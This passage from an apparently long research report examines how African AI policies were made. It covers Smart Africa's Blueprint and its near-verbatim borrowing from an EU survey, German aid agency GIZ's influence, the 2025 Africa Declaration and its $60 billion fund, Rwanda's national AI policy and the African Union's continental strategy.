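Sedola and colleagues drew six lessons from other countries' strategies. AI should serve a wider national plan, as in Denmark, where it was meant to ease a shortage of workers. Governments should balance encouragement with control, as Singapore did by giving companies a model governance framework separate from its national strategy. They should also involve researchers and firms from the start (Canada), commit to concrete actions (China), hold a public debate (Germany) and use the strategy to tell the world that they have a plan (the United Arab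 Emirates). Most of these examples describe what a government intended and give no figures for what it achieved, so they are weak evidence that the lessons came from results. Sedola and colleagues also praised the practical initiatives in a "Kenyan AI strategy" that was actually the 2019 report of a task force on blockchain and AI. Kenya had no AI strategy until 2025.

The blueprint advised governments to pass new laws only for specific problems that neither the market nor soft law could solve. It considered statutes necessary for copyright, patents, accountability and unfair competition. For the rest it favoured codes of conduct, technical standards and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It cited the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI as a foundation for national strategies, but its own advice was much closer to Singapore's approach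 than to the white paper's options for legal requirements on high-risk uses. The exception was data protection, where it urged every government without a law to make one a priority and called for a common African regulation to reassure investors.

At the continental level, they proposed a shared data space with aims like those of the EU's planned European Data Spaces, a cloud platform to pool national computing capacity, and joint regional investment funds financed by governments, industry and donors.

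Some of the contributors also appear in the advice. Sedola and colleagues pointed governments to standards from the engineers' association IEEE, training from GSMA and data-sharing work by UN Global Pulse, and used two Microsoft projects as examples. They also recommended working with donors, naming the World Bank, the European Commission and GIZ. A government that took the advice would be working with organisations that had helped to prepare it, though the contributors didn't necessarily write those passages.

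### Five pillars from Seville

The core of the Blueprint is a list of five areas that a national strategy should cover: human capital, "from lab to market", networking, infrastructure and regulation. Sedola and colleagues gave no source for the list where they set it out, but it matches the one in Van Roy (2020), *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the European Commission's research centre in Seville. The Blueprint's definitions are also almost word for word Van Roy's. Van Roy had sorted the policies in EU governments' AI strategies, sixteen of them published by February 2020, into these five groups so that the governments could compare their plans.

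| Area | Wording that both texts share | What the Blueprint changes |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | "reforms of educational systems towards inclusion of AI courses and programs" | "Continuing learning" becomes "continuing education" |
| From lab to market | "research and innovation in AI towards business growth in the private sector" | Adds a missing "with" after "experimenting" |
| Networking | "attracting foreign AI talented individuals and firms to the focal country" | "Promotion campaigns" becomes "promotional campaigns" |
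| Infrastructure | "initiatives to encourage data collection and responsible usage" | Drops the words "of it" after "usage" |
| Regulation | "policies for the development of ethical guidelines, legislative reforms" | Removes the brackets around "international" |

Most of the changes only tidy the English. The guide keeps the phrase "the focal country", which in Van Roy's survey means whichever European state a policy belongs to but in a guide for African governments refers to nothing in particular. The Commission allowed anyone to reuse the report as long as they gave credit and indicated changes. Yet Sedola and colleagues' list of existing frameworks includes the white paper, the OECD's recommendations and a World Economic Forum guide, but not Van Roy's survey.

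This passage was copied directly from an EU text into a document that promoted AI "for Africa by Africa". The consultants probably brought it in, since they wrote the text, but none of the eight editors removed it. The copying may have had little practical effect, because the passage sorts policies into categories rather than setting rules, and the five categories are broad enough to hold almost any AI policy.

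### Later texts that mention the Blueprint

The clearest citation of the Blueprint is in the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence of April 2025. Its preamble, reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists the Blueprint and the African Union's strategy among the texts with which the signatories aligned themselves. Smart Africa helped produce both the Declaration and the Blueprint, so it was partly citing itself.

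The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) thanks Olivier Gakwaya of Smart Africa, one of the Blueprint's editors, but it does not adopt the Blueprint's five pillars. Its focus areas are harnessing AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation. In the Carnegie Endowment (2025) survey, Munga and Quansah describe the African Union's text, not Smart Africa's, as the continent's "anchor" document.

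The evidence for influence on national strategies is weaker. Smart Africa took part in the work on Ghana's 2023 text, so the Blueprint's ideas could have entered it that way. An acknowledgement in a national strategy, or shared wording as unusual as "the focal country", would be much stronger evidence.

### How GIZ describes its role

GIZ has been frank about what Germany gets from the partnership. In the 2025 project paper, its staff listed "privileged access to decision-makers", gained through years of trust between GIZ and Smart Africa, among the project's success factors. They wrote that the alliance lets Germany contribute directly to digital policy frameworks that reach 40 countries and over 1.1 billion people, and help shape global debates on AI while promoting human rights, data protection and digital sovereignty. They also called the project GIZ's "Key Account to Smart Africa", using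 a sales term for an important customer.

In 2025, BMZ hosted a session on Africa's readiness for AI at the UN's Internet Governance Forum (Internet Governance Forum, *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*, 2025). Lacina Koné, the head of Smart Africa, used the session to explain the alliance's plans for an AI council.

The African side also gains. GIZ counts more than twenty joint products in fields including AI, data governance and payment systems. The project helps Smart Africa strengthen its organisation and find partners. The digital academy has trained over 5,000 people, including policymakers and regulators, in subjects such as AI and cybersecurity. Senegal's government worked with Smart Africa and another GIZ programme on a national data strategy containing 59 measures.

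GIZ's staff also described Smart Africa as an "honest broker" between African states, foreign partners and companies. That role is hard to reconcile with one of those partners having privileged access. But GIZ wrote the paper to promote a project that the German ministry pays for, so it had reason to overstate its influence.

The paper identifies the actor, the preferences and the channel that Simmons and colleagues look for in a case of pressure, but it contains no sign that Germany would withhold money from a government that chose different AI rules. Germany's role is better described as soft influence through expertise and regular contact with officials. That influence has continued. GIZ's project page *Accelerating Africa's digital economy*, updated in July 2026, lists support for "responsible AI Policies" in member states, closer cooperation with the EU and more investment opportunities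 for European and African businesses.

### The Africa Declaration

Rwanda's ICT ministry and its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa with the World Economic Forum in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025 (C4IR Rwanda, *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025*, 2025). The Declaration came out on the second day. According to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025), more than fifty countries worked on it, with Smart Africa, the Rwandan centre and the technology company Qhala as facilitators and support from the Gates Foundation.

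Accounts differ on who signed. The organisers' release, *Historic Declaration on Artificial Intelligence Launched at Global AI Summit on Africa* (Omilana, 2025), reported 54 signatories, including the African Union. Owili's *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund*, written for Kenya's public broadcaster, reported these as 54 countries. The law firm Deneys counted representatives of 52 countries in *A is for Africa*, while Werner's *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund* (2025) listed all 55 members of the African Union plus Smart Africa. Another published count is 49 countries. The organisers' 54 may consist of 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa, but that would not explain the count of 49.

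The signatories said they wanted to use AI to make African economies more competitive, to lead the world in ethical and inclusive adoption, and to govern the technology responsibly. CIL (2025), a law centre in Singapore, summarises the main commitments as African talent and research, open data, computing infrastructure under African control, an "Africa-first" market with regional hubs, national AI policies, a $60 billion fund and an Africa AI Council. The Blueprint had also called for talent, open data, shared computing and joint investment funds, but many AI plans contain these items. CIO Africa's *Africa's AI Declaration Is A Good Start* approved of the ambition but called the text "very, very fluffy in parts".

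The Declaration also proposed a scientific panel. The Council that Smart Africa set up seven months later is made up mostly of ministers and executives, and the release announcing it does not mention a panel.

### Sixty billion dollars

Press accounts differ on how settled the fund was. According to the organisers' release, the Declaration "announces the establishment" of the fund. Werner's headline says African leaders pledged it, but the article calls it "proposed". Owili wrote that the countries had agreed to "mobilize" at least $60 billion. Khoza (2025), in *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*, more cautiously described a fund "set to be established" with public, private and philanthropic capital.

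Khoza's wording fits best because the $60 billion was a target for money that the signatories hoped to raise from governments, companies and foundations. A pledge would normally have a named donor and an amount. There appears to be no public record of anyone paying into the fund by December 2026. The $20 million World Bank grant for the digital academy is much smaller, but it has a named donor and recipient.

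### The Africa AI Council

Smart Africa announced the Council in Rabat on 4 February 2025, two months before the Declaration, and planned to present its fifteen members in Kigali, according to CIO Africa's *Africa AI Council Launches to Drive Continent's AI Innovation* (2025). Smart Africa, the African Union Commission and the ITU chose the members from more than 400 applications, but Smart Africa's board did not establish the Council until November 2025, around the time of the alliance's Transform Africa Summit in Conakry, Guinea.

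Seven members are ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight are officially "independent". Four of these work for the Gates Foundation, Google, Microsoft and the Middle East and Africa arm of the French telecoms company Orange. The remaining four are the founder of the AI company InstaDeep, the director of a hub for African-language AI, a data science professor at the University of Pretoria and the editor of a Tunisian technology site. Microsoft had also contributed to the Blueprint, and the Gates Foundation had supported the Declaration. Google, Microsoft and Orange were also part of the partnerships that Smart Africa announced at Conakry, according to Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* (2025). Koné closed the summit by calling the alliance's partners "the co-architects of Africa's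 digital sovereignty", according to a press release carried by the SAMENA Council, a telecoms industry group.

The Council can recommend but not regulate. It held its inaugural meeting on 24 January 2026 (MEA Tech Watch, *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council*, 2026) and first met in person at a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (2026) describes the results only in general terms, as progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships.

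Its six working groups cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) proposed a temporary group on AI safety before the members were chosen. None of the six is named for AI safety, although the governance group could take up the subject.

On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an "AI Leaders Collective" to help the working groups. According to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026), officials, researchers and companies will take one question at a time and compare what has and has not worked elsewhere. If they do, this would be learning as political scientists use the term, unlike most of the Blueprint's examples. The two organisations have not said when the first sessions will be held or how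 they will choose participants. Investment is still on the list of subjects for advice, twenty months after the Declaration announced the fund.

### The missing template

In 2021 Sedola and colleagues advised against proposing one AI policy for the whole continent, because African countries were developing along different paths. By 2025 Smart Africa was working on a "harmonised" AI policy template, which member states could presumably adapt. The main public source on the template is the Carnegie Endowment newsletter *What's Next for Africa's AI Future?* (2025). Carnegie's Africa programme acted as a "thought partner" to Smart Africa and joined a workshop with African government representatives in Geneva that summer to discuss a common model for AI policies. According to the newsletter, the template was due to launch at the Conakry summit in November.

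The newsletter does not name the template's drafters or describe its contents. "Thought partner" suggests that Carnegie staff gave advice, but they may also have written part of the text. GIZ may have been involved too, since its project includes helping member states with AI policy, but no acknowledgement confirms this. The template is easy to confuse with *AI Playbook* (Anthony, 2025), a guide for policymakers by a Carnegie author that GIZ published the same year with a network of African and Asian officials.

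Reports from Conakry do not mention a template. Biometric Update lists many launches, including the AI Council, a platform to connect investors with start-ups, and a system for checking digital identities across borders. Business Insider Africa's *Africa accelerates plans for a single digital market by 2030* (2025) highlights the same investment and data-exchange projects, along with digital identity. Smart Africa may have postponed the template, circulated it privately among governments or folded it into the Council's work on governance.

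No government is known to have used it by December 2026. Most national strategies came out before the Conakry summit, so their drafters could not have worked from a finished version. Ghana and Mauritius launched theirs five months after the summit, but the outside partners on record for those launches were other organisations. Six French-speaking West African countries adopted a shared AI governance framework in July 2026. The advocacy organisation Niyel led that initiative, according to *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026).

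## Rwanda: a national policy written with outside support

Rwanda's ICT ministry asked for a national AI policy in early 2020, and the Cabinet approved one in April 2023. A German aid programme, a think tank and a Kigali centre tied to the World Economic Forum helped write it. Rwanda's is the best-documented African case of outside drafting help. The first full draft dates from July 2021, four months before Smart Africa published its Blueprint, so Rwanda's drafters could not have copied the finished Blueprint, although staff of the same German programme worked on both texts.

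### From the first request to Cabinet approval

The think tank was The Future Society, which had analysed national AI strategies in partnership with the World Bank. In 2020 it was starting a programme to advise governments in the Global South on theirs. Its session outline for the Internet Governance Forum (2020) describes the Rwandan job. The ICT ministry and the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA) had engaged The Future Society for 2020–2021 through FAIR Forward, GIZ's AI programme. The Future Society thought Rwanda needed a national policy, ethical guidelines and a practical plan for carrying them out. GIZ probably paid, since its staff call The Future Society a "service contractor" in their account of Ghana's strategy, but the fee does not appear to be public.

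Anthony, Govender and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the process in *The AI Policy Playbook*. All but one of them worked for GIZ, so they were partly describing their own programme. Drafting began in July 2020, and from September to the following June the team ran workshops, interviews and surveys. A first draft was ready in July 2021. Ministries checked it in workshops from June to September, apparently in 2022, and the team finished the text that October. Cabinet approval took another six months. If The Future Society's engagement ended on schedule, Rwandan officials handled most of the checking without its help.

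The team studied Rwanda's existing digital policies, reviewed other countries' AI policies and listed the strengths and weaknesses of the local AI sector. It interviewed more than 35 people working on AI in Rwanda and consulted experts at the OECD and the World Economic Forum. More than 120 people took part in eight workshops, two for people from six sectors and six for public bodies to comment on the draft. Anthony and colleagues name ministries, companies and universities as the key participants and do not mention civil society.

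Officials from the agriculture, health, transport and education ministries also took a week-long crash course on AI and its governance so that they could contribute more to the policy. This was sensible preparation, but it gave the course's designers a chance to shape how officials saw the subject.

The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR) in Kigali is harder to classify. The World Economic Forum and Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation set it up in 2020 as the first African member of the Forum's network. In *The National AI Policy*, the published summary, the ministry wrote that it and RURA developed the policy "with support" from GIZ, C4IR and The Future Society. Anthony and colleagues instead list C4IR as one of three leaders of the process. In *Rwanda's AI strategy*, the World Economic Forum credits the centre with adapting international ideas to the country's needs.

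C4IR also studied internally what AI could be worth to Rwanda's economy, which helped the drafters explain its value in different sectors. Later, a small group from the ministry and the centre took the draft through to Cabinet. Anthony and colleagues think it might otherwise have been shelved. Rwandan officials wanted the policy enough to work on it for nearly two more years, regardless of who supplied the first draft.

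### Six priorities and seventy-odd activities

The ministry grouped the policy's six priority areas into enablers, accelerators and one safeguard. Under these it made 14 recommendations and planned activities for the financial years 2023/24 to 2027/28. The ministry counts 73 activities, but its published list has 75 because it used the numbers 49 and 50 twice.

| Priority area | Group | Activities listed | Examples |
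|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and AI literacy | Enabler | 21 | Tax relief for employers who retrain staff; special visas for AI specialists |
| Infrastructure and computing power | Enabler | 18 | Government cloud strategy; plans for a very large data centre serving the continent |
| Data | Enabler | 7 | Rules for sharing data; better public data sets |
| AI in the public sector | Accelerator | 10 | Guidelines for buying AI; yearly index of Rwanda's readiness |
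| AI in the private sector | Accelerator | 12 | Five national AI projects; a fund to invest in start-ups |
| Ethical guidelines | Safeguard | 7 | Ethics duties for ministries' digital officers; test projects under RURA's supervision |

More than half of the activities concern skills and infrastructure. The ethics activities are mostly about promoting and updating RURA's guidelines, and none creates a penalty or bans a use of AI.

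The ministry described the guidelines as part of the policy, but they took longer to appear, and Anthony and colleagues still listed them as "forthcoming" in February 2025. In 2024 an official named Muvunyi explained some of RURA's principles to The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, in an article republished by allAfrica. They included beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and autonomy (keeping people in control). These terms come from medical ethics, and none is a heading in the OECD's AI Principles.

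To run the plan, the ministry proposed setting up its own Responsible AI Office in the policy's first year. The Office would coordinate the other institutions, monitor progress and represent Rwanda abroad. The ministry also gave C4IR, which had helped write the plan, sole or joint charge of more than a dozen activities, including most of those on data.

The full implementation plan has a budget, according to the ministry, but the published summary leaves out the figures. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much the government meant to spend or how much it expected donors to contribute.

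### Rwandan plans and foreign models

The ministry presented the policy as building on Vision 2050, which sets out Rwanda's long-term development goals, and the Smart Rwanda Master Plan of 2015, which aimed to make information technology a main export and a source of jobs. Rwanda has about 14 million people and a small domestic market, so the ministry wanted to host computing for the region, attract foreign students and become "Africa's AI Lab". The AI policy's plans for a data centre, visas and tax relief serve these goals.

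Foreign influence on particular passages is harder to identify because Rwanda's ministry, unlike Egypt's National Council for AI, did not list the foreign texts it used. The best evidence of that influence is that the team reviewed other countries' policies and consulted the OECD and the Forum.

Singapore has left the clearest trace in the document itself. The ministry's list of abbreviations includes Singapore's National AI Office, although the summary does not mention it again. The full policy probably discusses that office, perhaps as a model for the Responsible AI Office. The ministry also wanted Rwanda to join international platforms that shape the use of AI, and listed "PDPC", presumably Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, among them. GIZ is on the same list, so the ministry saw the German agency as a body that set norms as well as a source of help.

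One measure of success was Rwanda's position in a well-known international index of AI readiness, and the ministry suggested subscribing to one by the OECD, Stanford University or Tortoise Media. This gave officials a reason to adopt whatever the index makers reward, even if no donor asked them to.

### What became of the plan

By June 2024, none of the countries Anthony and colleagues studied had begun to carry out its AI policy. The OECD's *The National AI Policy* (2025) names the Responsible AI Office as one of the bodies in charge of implementation, but describes its duties in the future tense and records no evaluation. That entry was current in December 2025, about halfway through the five-year plan.

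The Cabinet approved a new National AI Agency on 8 June 2026. In an article republished by allAfrica, The New Times called it Rwanda's first institution dedicated to AI, so the Responsible AI Office had at most been a unit inside the ministry. The agency is responsible for research, skills, investment, and AI ethics and safety. On 27 October President Paul Kagame appointed three of its senior officials, allAfrica reported. The chief operations officer, Olivier Twagirayezu, had worked at Smart Africa for five years and then run the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub.

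In *TechHub Chronicles* (2025), Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation reported that the Gates Foundation had committed $7.5 million to the hub. C4IR hosts the hub, which is meant to speed up the use of AI in health, agriculture and education. The government also issued a national data-sharing policy in 2025, which fits the 2023 plan's work on data.

Some of Rwanda's most detailed rules on AI now come from its central bank. In June 2026 the National Bank of Rwanda told banks and other financial firms, in its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2026), to keep an inventory of their AI systems and to assess the impact of high-risk ones before using them. The EU AI Act also has a "high-risk" category, but the term is common in banking, so it alone is poor evidence of a Brussels effect.

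### FAIR Forward and its network of officials

FAIR Forward ran from 2019 to 2026. Germany's development ministry, BMZ, funded it, and GIZ carried it out in Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda. Its goals were open training data and AI technology, local technical skills, and policy frameworks for responsible AI. Its partners included several organisations also discussed in connection with Smart Africa, among them GFA Consulting, Qhala and the Gates Foundation.

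*FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (Dubey, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) claims that over 165 million people benefit from better governance frameworks. Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa together had about 166 million inhabitants in 2023, so GIZ's staff seem to have counted everyone in the countries they advised, whether or not a policy had affected them.

In late 2021 the programme also ran an online course for government staff from six of its partner countries, all except Indonesia. About twenty of them founded the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network in Cape Town in March 2022. The Network met in Kigali in 2023, where 21 officials compared their work on AI strategies, data strategies and procurement, according to BMZ's *A collective voice for responsible and open AI*. Indonesia joined in 2024. That October the members met in Naivasha, Kenya, and discussed how to define AI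 in law and whether to base regulation on principles, rights or risks, according to BMZ's *Intelligent technology meets smart politics*.

Ghana is the best example of how a method can pass from one government to another through such contacts. Its officials started drafting a strategy in February 2022 and held a workshop with Rwanda the same month, before Rwanda's draft had reached Cabinet. GIZ supported both governments, and The Future Society worked for both.

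| | Rwanda | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Start of drafting to final draft | July 2020 to October 2022 | February to October 2022 |
| Interviews with local AI specialists | More than 35 | More than 40 |
| Workshops across sectors | Two | Four |
| Study of strengths and weaknesses | Yes | Yes |
| Use of foreign policies | Review of national AI policies | Review of national AI policies, and the workshop with Rwanda |
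| Check of the draft | Workshops with public bodies | Workshops and interviews |

Anthony and colleagues described both cases, so some of the similarity may come from how they wrote about them. But two governments that shared a funder and a contractor and were in direct contact would probably have produced similar documents even if neither had wanted to copy the other.

Peer learning did not always produce a national strategy. The Indian state of Telangana took part in the 2021 course and chose to write guidelines for buying AI, because its existing rules on IT purchases did not cover problems specific to AI. In Kenya, local organisations first produced a guide for people who build and use AI, because they thought elections made it a bad time for a policy. GIZ supported both projects, which suggests it did not insist on one kind of document.

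The Playbook came out in February 2025. Anthony and colleagues concluded that there is "no single template" for AI policy, and warned governments about pressure to adopt the first models from the EU, China or the United States. They advised governments to allow at least 12 months for drafting, nine for validation and six for approval, to begin with a study of local strengths and weaknesses, and to name a body responsible for each activity. Many of their examples came from Rwanda. Governments that follow this advice will go through a similar process, even if their strategies have different priorities.

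GIZ now offers the method more widely. Its *Five FAIR Forward products and replication kit for practitioners* (2026) lists "Designing effective AI policies" among the services that GIZ or other institutions can provide to governments.

### Expertise and the funder's agenda

The best argument for outside help is that Rwanda had few specialists. In February 2026, the International Science Council still described the country's AI sector as being in its early stages. That June, in a column on allAfrica, Carl Mabuka of the New Times recalled looking for somebody in Kigali who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language, and finding two people, both booked for the year. A ministry hiring from so small a pool would have struggled to survey dozens of foreign strategies alone. But adapting a language model and drafting a policy take different skills, so the story is only indirect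 evidence of a shortage of drafters.

Rwanda also kept control of the main decisions. The ministry requested the policy, public bodies commented on the draft in six workshops, and the Cabinet approved the result. There is no sign that GIZ made its funding conditional on particular content.

Critics of such arrangements can cite the funder, BMZ, which wrote in *Artificial intelligence for development cooperation* that FAIR Forward "implements Germany's AI strategy internationally". BMZ's *FAIR Forward* lists a political environment for "values-based AI" among the initiative's aims. Germany therefore had a preference about the norms its partners adopted and a way to promote it. A French Treasury note on Rwanda calls GIZ the main partner in the country's AI sector and credits German aid with a part in the drafting. BMZ goes further, writing that FAIR Forward "has developed" AI strategies and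 frameworks in Rwanda and five other countries, whereas Rwanda's ministry claims that role for itself and RURA.

National sign-off does not fully resolve this criticism, because ministers can reject a draft but rarely see the options left out of it. In Rwanda, staff or contractors of the funder helped choose which foreign policies to review and which experts to consult.

Open-source AI offers a partial test of whether the German agenda changed the policy's text. FAIR Forward promoted it everywhere, and Anthony and colleagues advised governments to encourage it or even give it priority. In its published summary, Rwanda's ministry planned to open up data sets but stated no preference for open-source software. The summary also included the data centre, the visas and the tax breaks, which were not among FAIR Forward's goals. The German influence is therefore easier to see in the way Rwanda made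 its policy, and in the language of responsible AI, than in the government's economic priorities.

### Does Rwanda now export norms?

From the start, Rwanda's ministry wanted to influence other countries. One of its measures of success was the number of international platforms on which Rwanda could "guide adoption of standard guidelines across partner countries". The government has since hosted the summit that produced the 2025 Kigali declaration.

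Rwanda's most direct attempt to write norms for others is the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which it produced with Singapore. The New Times reported in a 2024 headline on allAfrica that the two governments would lead the work. Rwanda's drafters had apparently looked to Singapore for ideas a few years earlier. Joint leadership does not show how much of the content came from Rwanda, and there is no clear evidence yet that any other government has based a policy on the playbook.

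Senegal provides firmer evidence of interest in Rwanda's example. After Senegal wrote its AI strategy in June and July 2023, a group of Senegalese officials, academics and business people went to Kigali to learn how to carry it out. Enabel, Belgium's development agency, led the tour as part of a joint African Union and EU project. According to D4D Hub's *Implementing a national AI policy*, the visitors met the ICT ministry, then spent much of the second day at GIZ's digital centre hearing about FAIR Forward. They learned that Rwanda preferred flexible guidelines to strict regulation.

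A Belgian agency took Senegalese officials to Rwanda, where they learned partly about a German programme. The strategy already existed, so the tour could not have shaped it. The delegation made four recommendations, mostly administrative, including that Senegal should have a single office for dealing with technical and financial partners.

Rwanda's leaders have continued to present the country as a voice on AI policy. *'A Market, Not a Participant'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva set out three questions for judging whether a country takes part in the AI economy or is only a market for it. Other governments have not always treated Rwanda as a model, however. Mauritania's 2024 strategy has chapters on several foreign countries, but none on Rwanda.

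## The African Union's continental strategy and the regional blocs

African ministers first asked for joint work on AI in 2019, before Rwanda's ICT ministry requested a national policy, but the African Union did not adopt a continental strategy until July 2024. Most of the drafting took place in the four months before adoption. UNESCO helped pay for the drafting, the OECD hosted some of the drafters, and a late revision added the names of three foreign laws. The East African Community followed with its own strategy in 2026, with German support.

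### Two committees of ministers, two drafts

The AU prepares many of its policies in Specialised Technical Committees, each made up of ministers for related subjects. In 2019 the committee for communication and ICT met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and asked member states to set up a working group on AI, which Egypt chaired. According to the Continental AI Strategy, the group's tasks included studying the creation of a think tank to recommend joint projects.

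The group did little in public for several years. Yilma and Wodajo write that it first met in February 2021, but Hendawy and Ansari date the first meeting to 2019. For the 2021 date, Yilma and Wodajo cite an Egyptian ministry page that they date to 2019, so one of their two dates must be wrong. In May 2022, a report emerged that two other bodies were drafting the continental strategy, the AU's High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies, a group of scientists who advise the Union, and AUDA-NEPAD, the Union's development agency. Yilma and Wodajo could not tell whether this work was part of the process begun at Sharm El Sheikh.

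The panel's history suggests that it was separate from the working group. According to AUDA-NEPAD, the committee of ministers for education, science and technology had called for expert advice on new technologies, and the chair of the AU Commission appointed the panel's first ten members in December 2016. The panel therefore originated with the science ministers and the working group with the ICT ministers, so both groups could reasonably think that AI was their subject.

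In February 2024 the panel finished a first draft of its roadmap, subtitled "Contributing towards a continental AU strategy on AI". Yaye Kène Gassama of Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar chaired the panel. AUDA-NEPAD lists 27 researchers as contributors, most of them at African universities and companies. They included Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, Kathleen Siminyu of the Mozilla Foundation and Darlington Akogo, who works on AI for health and farming in Ghana. Few African AI texts give this much credit to people who work on the technology.

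The roadmap has six pillars: human capital, infrastructure and data, an enabling environment, the economic climate for AI, partnerships, and monitoring. It proposes an African Artificial Intelligence Research Institute working across several countries, a second institute for digital entrepreneurs, and data centres shared by several countries. It also proposes training in the main regional languages and tax cuts to help small firms use AI.

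As in Rwanda's policy, the list of abbreviations gives some idea of what the drafters had read. It includes Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and a self-assessment guide for organisations that accompanies Singapore's governance framework. It also includes the Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy, so at least one group of later African drafters knew about the continent's first national plan.

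The AU didn't use the roadmap as its strategy. The strategy's account of earlier African work on AI cites a report that the panel published in 2021 but omits the roadmap's February 2024 draft, although three AUDA-NEPAD staff members contributed to the strategy. The draft covers 2024 to 2033, while the strategy covers 2025 to 2030. AUDA-NEPAD released the roadmap in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AU summit in Addis Ababa, as a "complementary resource". According to Yilma and Wodajo, the roadmap's governance recommendations are only general.

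### Eight months from outline to adoption

The ICT ministers met in Addis Ababa in November 2023 and approved a Conceptual Framework on AI, which outlined what a continental strategy should contain. The Executive Council endorsed the framework at its next session and told the AU Commission to speed up work on the strategy.

In March 2024 the Commission's officers and the strategy's drafters attended the African Union–OECD AI Dialogue, hosted by the OECD. One of the reported results was an "opportunity" to share information and best practices that would inform the AU's strategy, so the OECD hoped to influence the text. In April the Commission held online consultations on the benefits of AI, its risks and ethical governance, African capabilities, and cooperation within and beyond the continent. It had a complete draft by May. The ICT ministers then endorsed the strategy. In an African Union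 press release, Amani Abou-Zeid, the AU commissioner for infrastructure and energy, welcomed it as timely and said that AI systems should reflect Africa's languages, culture and history. The Executive Council adopted the text at its session in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024.

Yilma and Wodajo call this process rushed and opaque. The AU drafted and checked a strategy for 55 countries in about four months, whereas GIZ staff later recommended at least 21 months for one country's policy.

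The haste left mistakes in the strategy. It says AI could contribute $1.5 trillion to Africa, equates this with 6% of the continent's GDP, and credits the figures to the consultancy PwC. Elsewhere it puts the continent's combined GDP at about $3.4 trillion, which would make $1.5 trillion about 44%. It also describes the EU AI Act as part of a package for "the Eurozone", although the Act applies to the whole EU, including countries that do not use the euro. Both errors were already in the May draft, and nobody caught them before adoption. A team that had studied the EU's law closely would probably not have made the second one.

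### Who wrote it and who paid

The adopted text acknowledges about fifty people. Abou-Zeid led the work, and Souhila Amazouz, a senior digital policy officer at the Commission, coordinated the AU's technical team. The largest group came from AU departments and agencies, including the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and AFRIPOL, the AU's police body. Eleven people from the working group on AI took part, but the list omits their countries. Five regional economic communities sent staff: the East African Community, ECOWAS in West Africa, ECCAS in Central Africa, SADC in Southern Africa, and COMESA, the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa.

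UNESCO supplied at least five of the named contributors, more than any other outside organisation. The UN Economic Commission for Africa supplied two, and Smart Africa and the African Development Bank one each. Neither the OECD nor GIZ is listed, although the drafters described GIZ's FAIR Forward programme in their survey of projects on the continent.

The acknowledgements end with Lishan Adam, Linda Bonyo and Rachel Adams, who are listed without an organisation. They may have been the main writers. The account of the March dialogue distinguishes the drafters from the Commission's officers, which suggests that people outside the Commission wrote the strategy, and these three are the most likely candidates. But this is an inference, because the acknowledgements don't state their roles.

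The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024) credits UNESCO with "Technical and Financial support". In the adopted version, the Commission thanks UNESCO only for "technical support". The UN agency presumably still helped pay for the final text, but the acknowledgements no longer mention its funding. Neither version gives the amount.

UNESCO's methods are prominent in the continental strategy. The strategy describes the UNESCO Recommendation as a global framework that helps countries write their own ethical guidelines, and presents UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, a tool for judging the effects of a particular AI system, as an example of best practice. It also calls on member states to use readiness assessments when preparing national strategies, and the assessment it describes is UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology. A government that followed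 this advice would probably turn to UNESCO, which helped pay for the strategy.

UNESCO's Recommendation is less foreign to Africa than the EU AI Act, because African governments had a say in it but no vote on the EU's law.

The strategy contains one plausible trace of the OECD. Its principle on putting people first says that AI should promote "inclusive growth, sustainable development, well-being and cultural renaissance". The first three items are the title of the OECD's first principle, in the same order, and the AU added the fourth. But by 2024 the OECD's phrase was so common that the drafters could have found it almost anywhere, so the match is not good evidence that the March dialogue changed the text.

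### What changed between May and July

Comparing the May draft with the adopted strategy is the best way to see what officials and ministers changed after the drafters finished.

| Passage | Draft of May 2024 | Text adopted in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign best practice | No examples | Names the EU AI Act, the "Canadian AI and Data Act" and the "UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation" |
| Model regulations for member states | Models that states can adapt | Models that draw on "global and regional experiences" and that states can adapt |
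| Source of research and advice | A regional AI observatory | An advisory board on AI |
| Action areas | 14 | 15, with information integrity and media literacy added |
| Opportunities in the summary | Include gender equality and freedom of expression | Neither appears; access to information remains |
| Groups at risk of discrimination, in the summary | Include ethnic minorities | Ethnic minorities no longer appear |
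| Start-ups, in the summary | Should check their effects on human rights and assess gender-related risks | No such duty |
| Chapter on implementation | Has a summary of actions and outcomes | Has a section on raising money instead |

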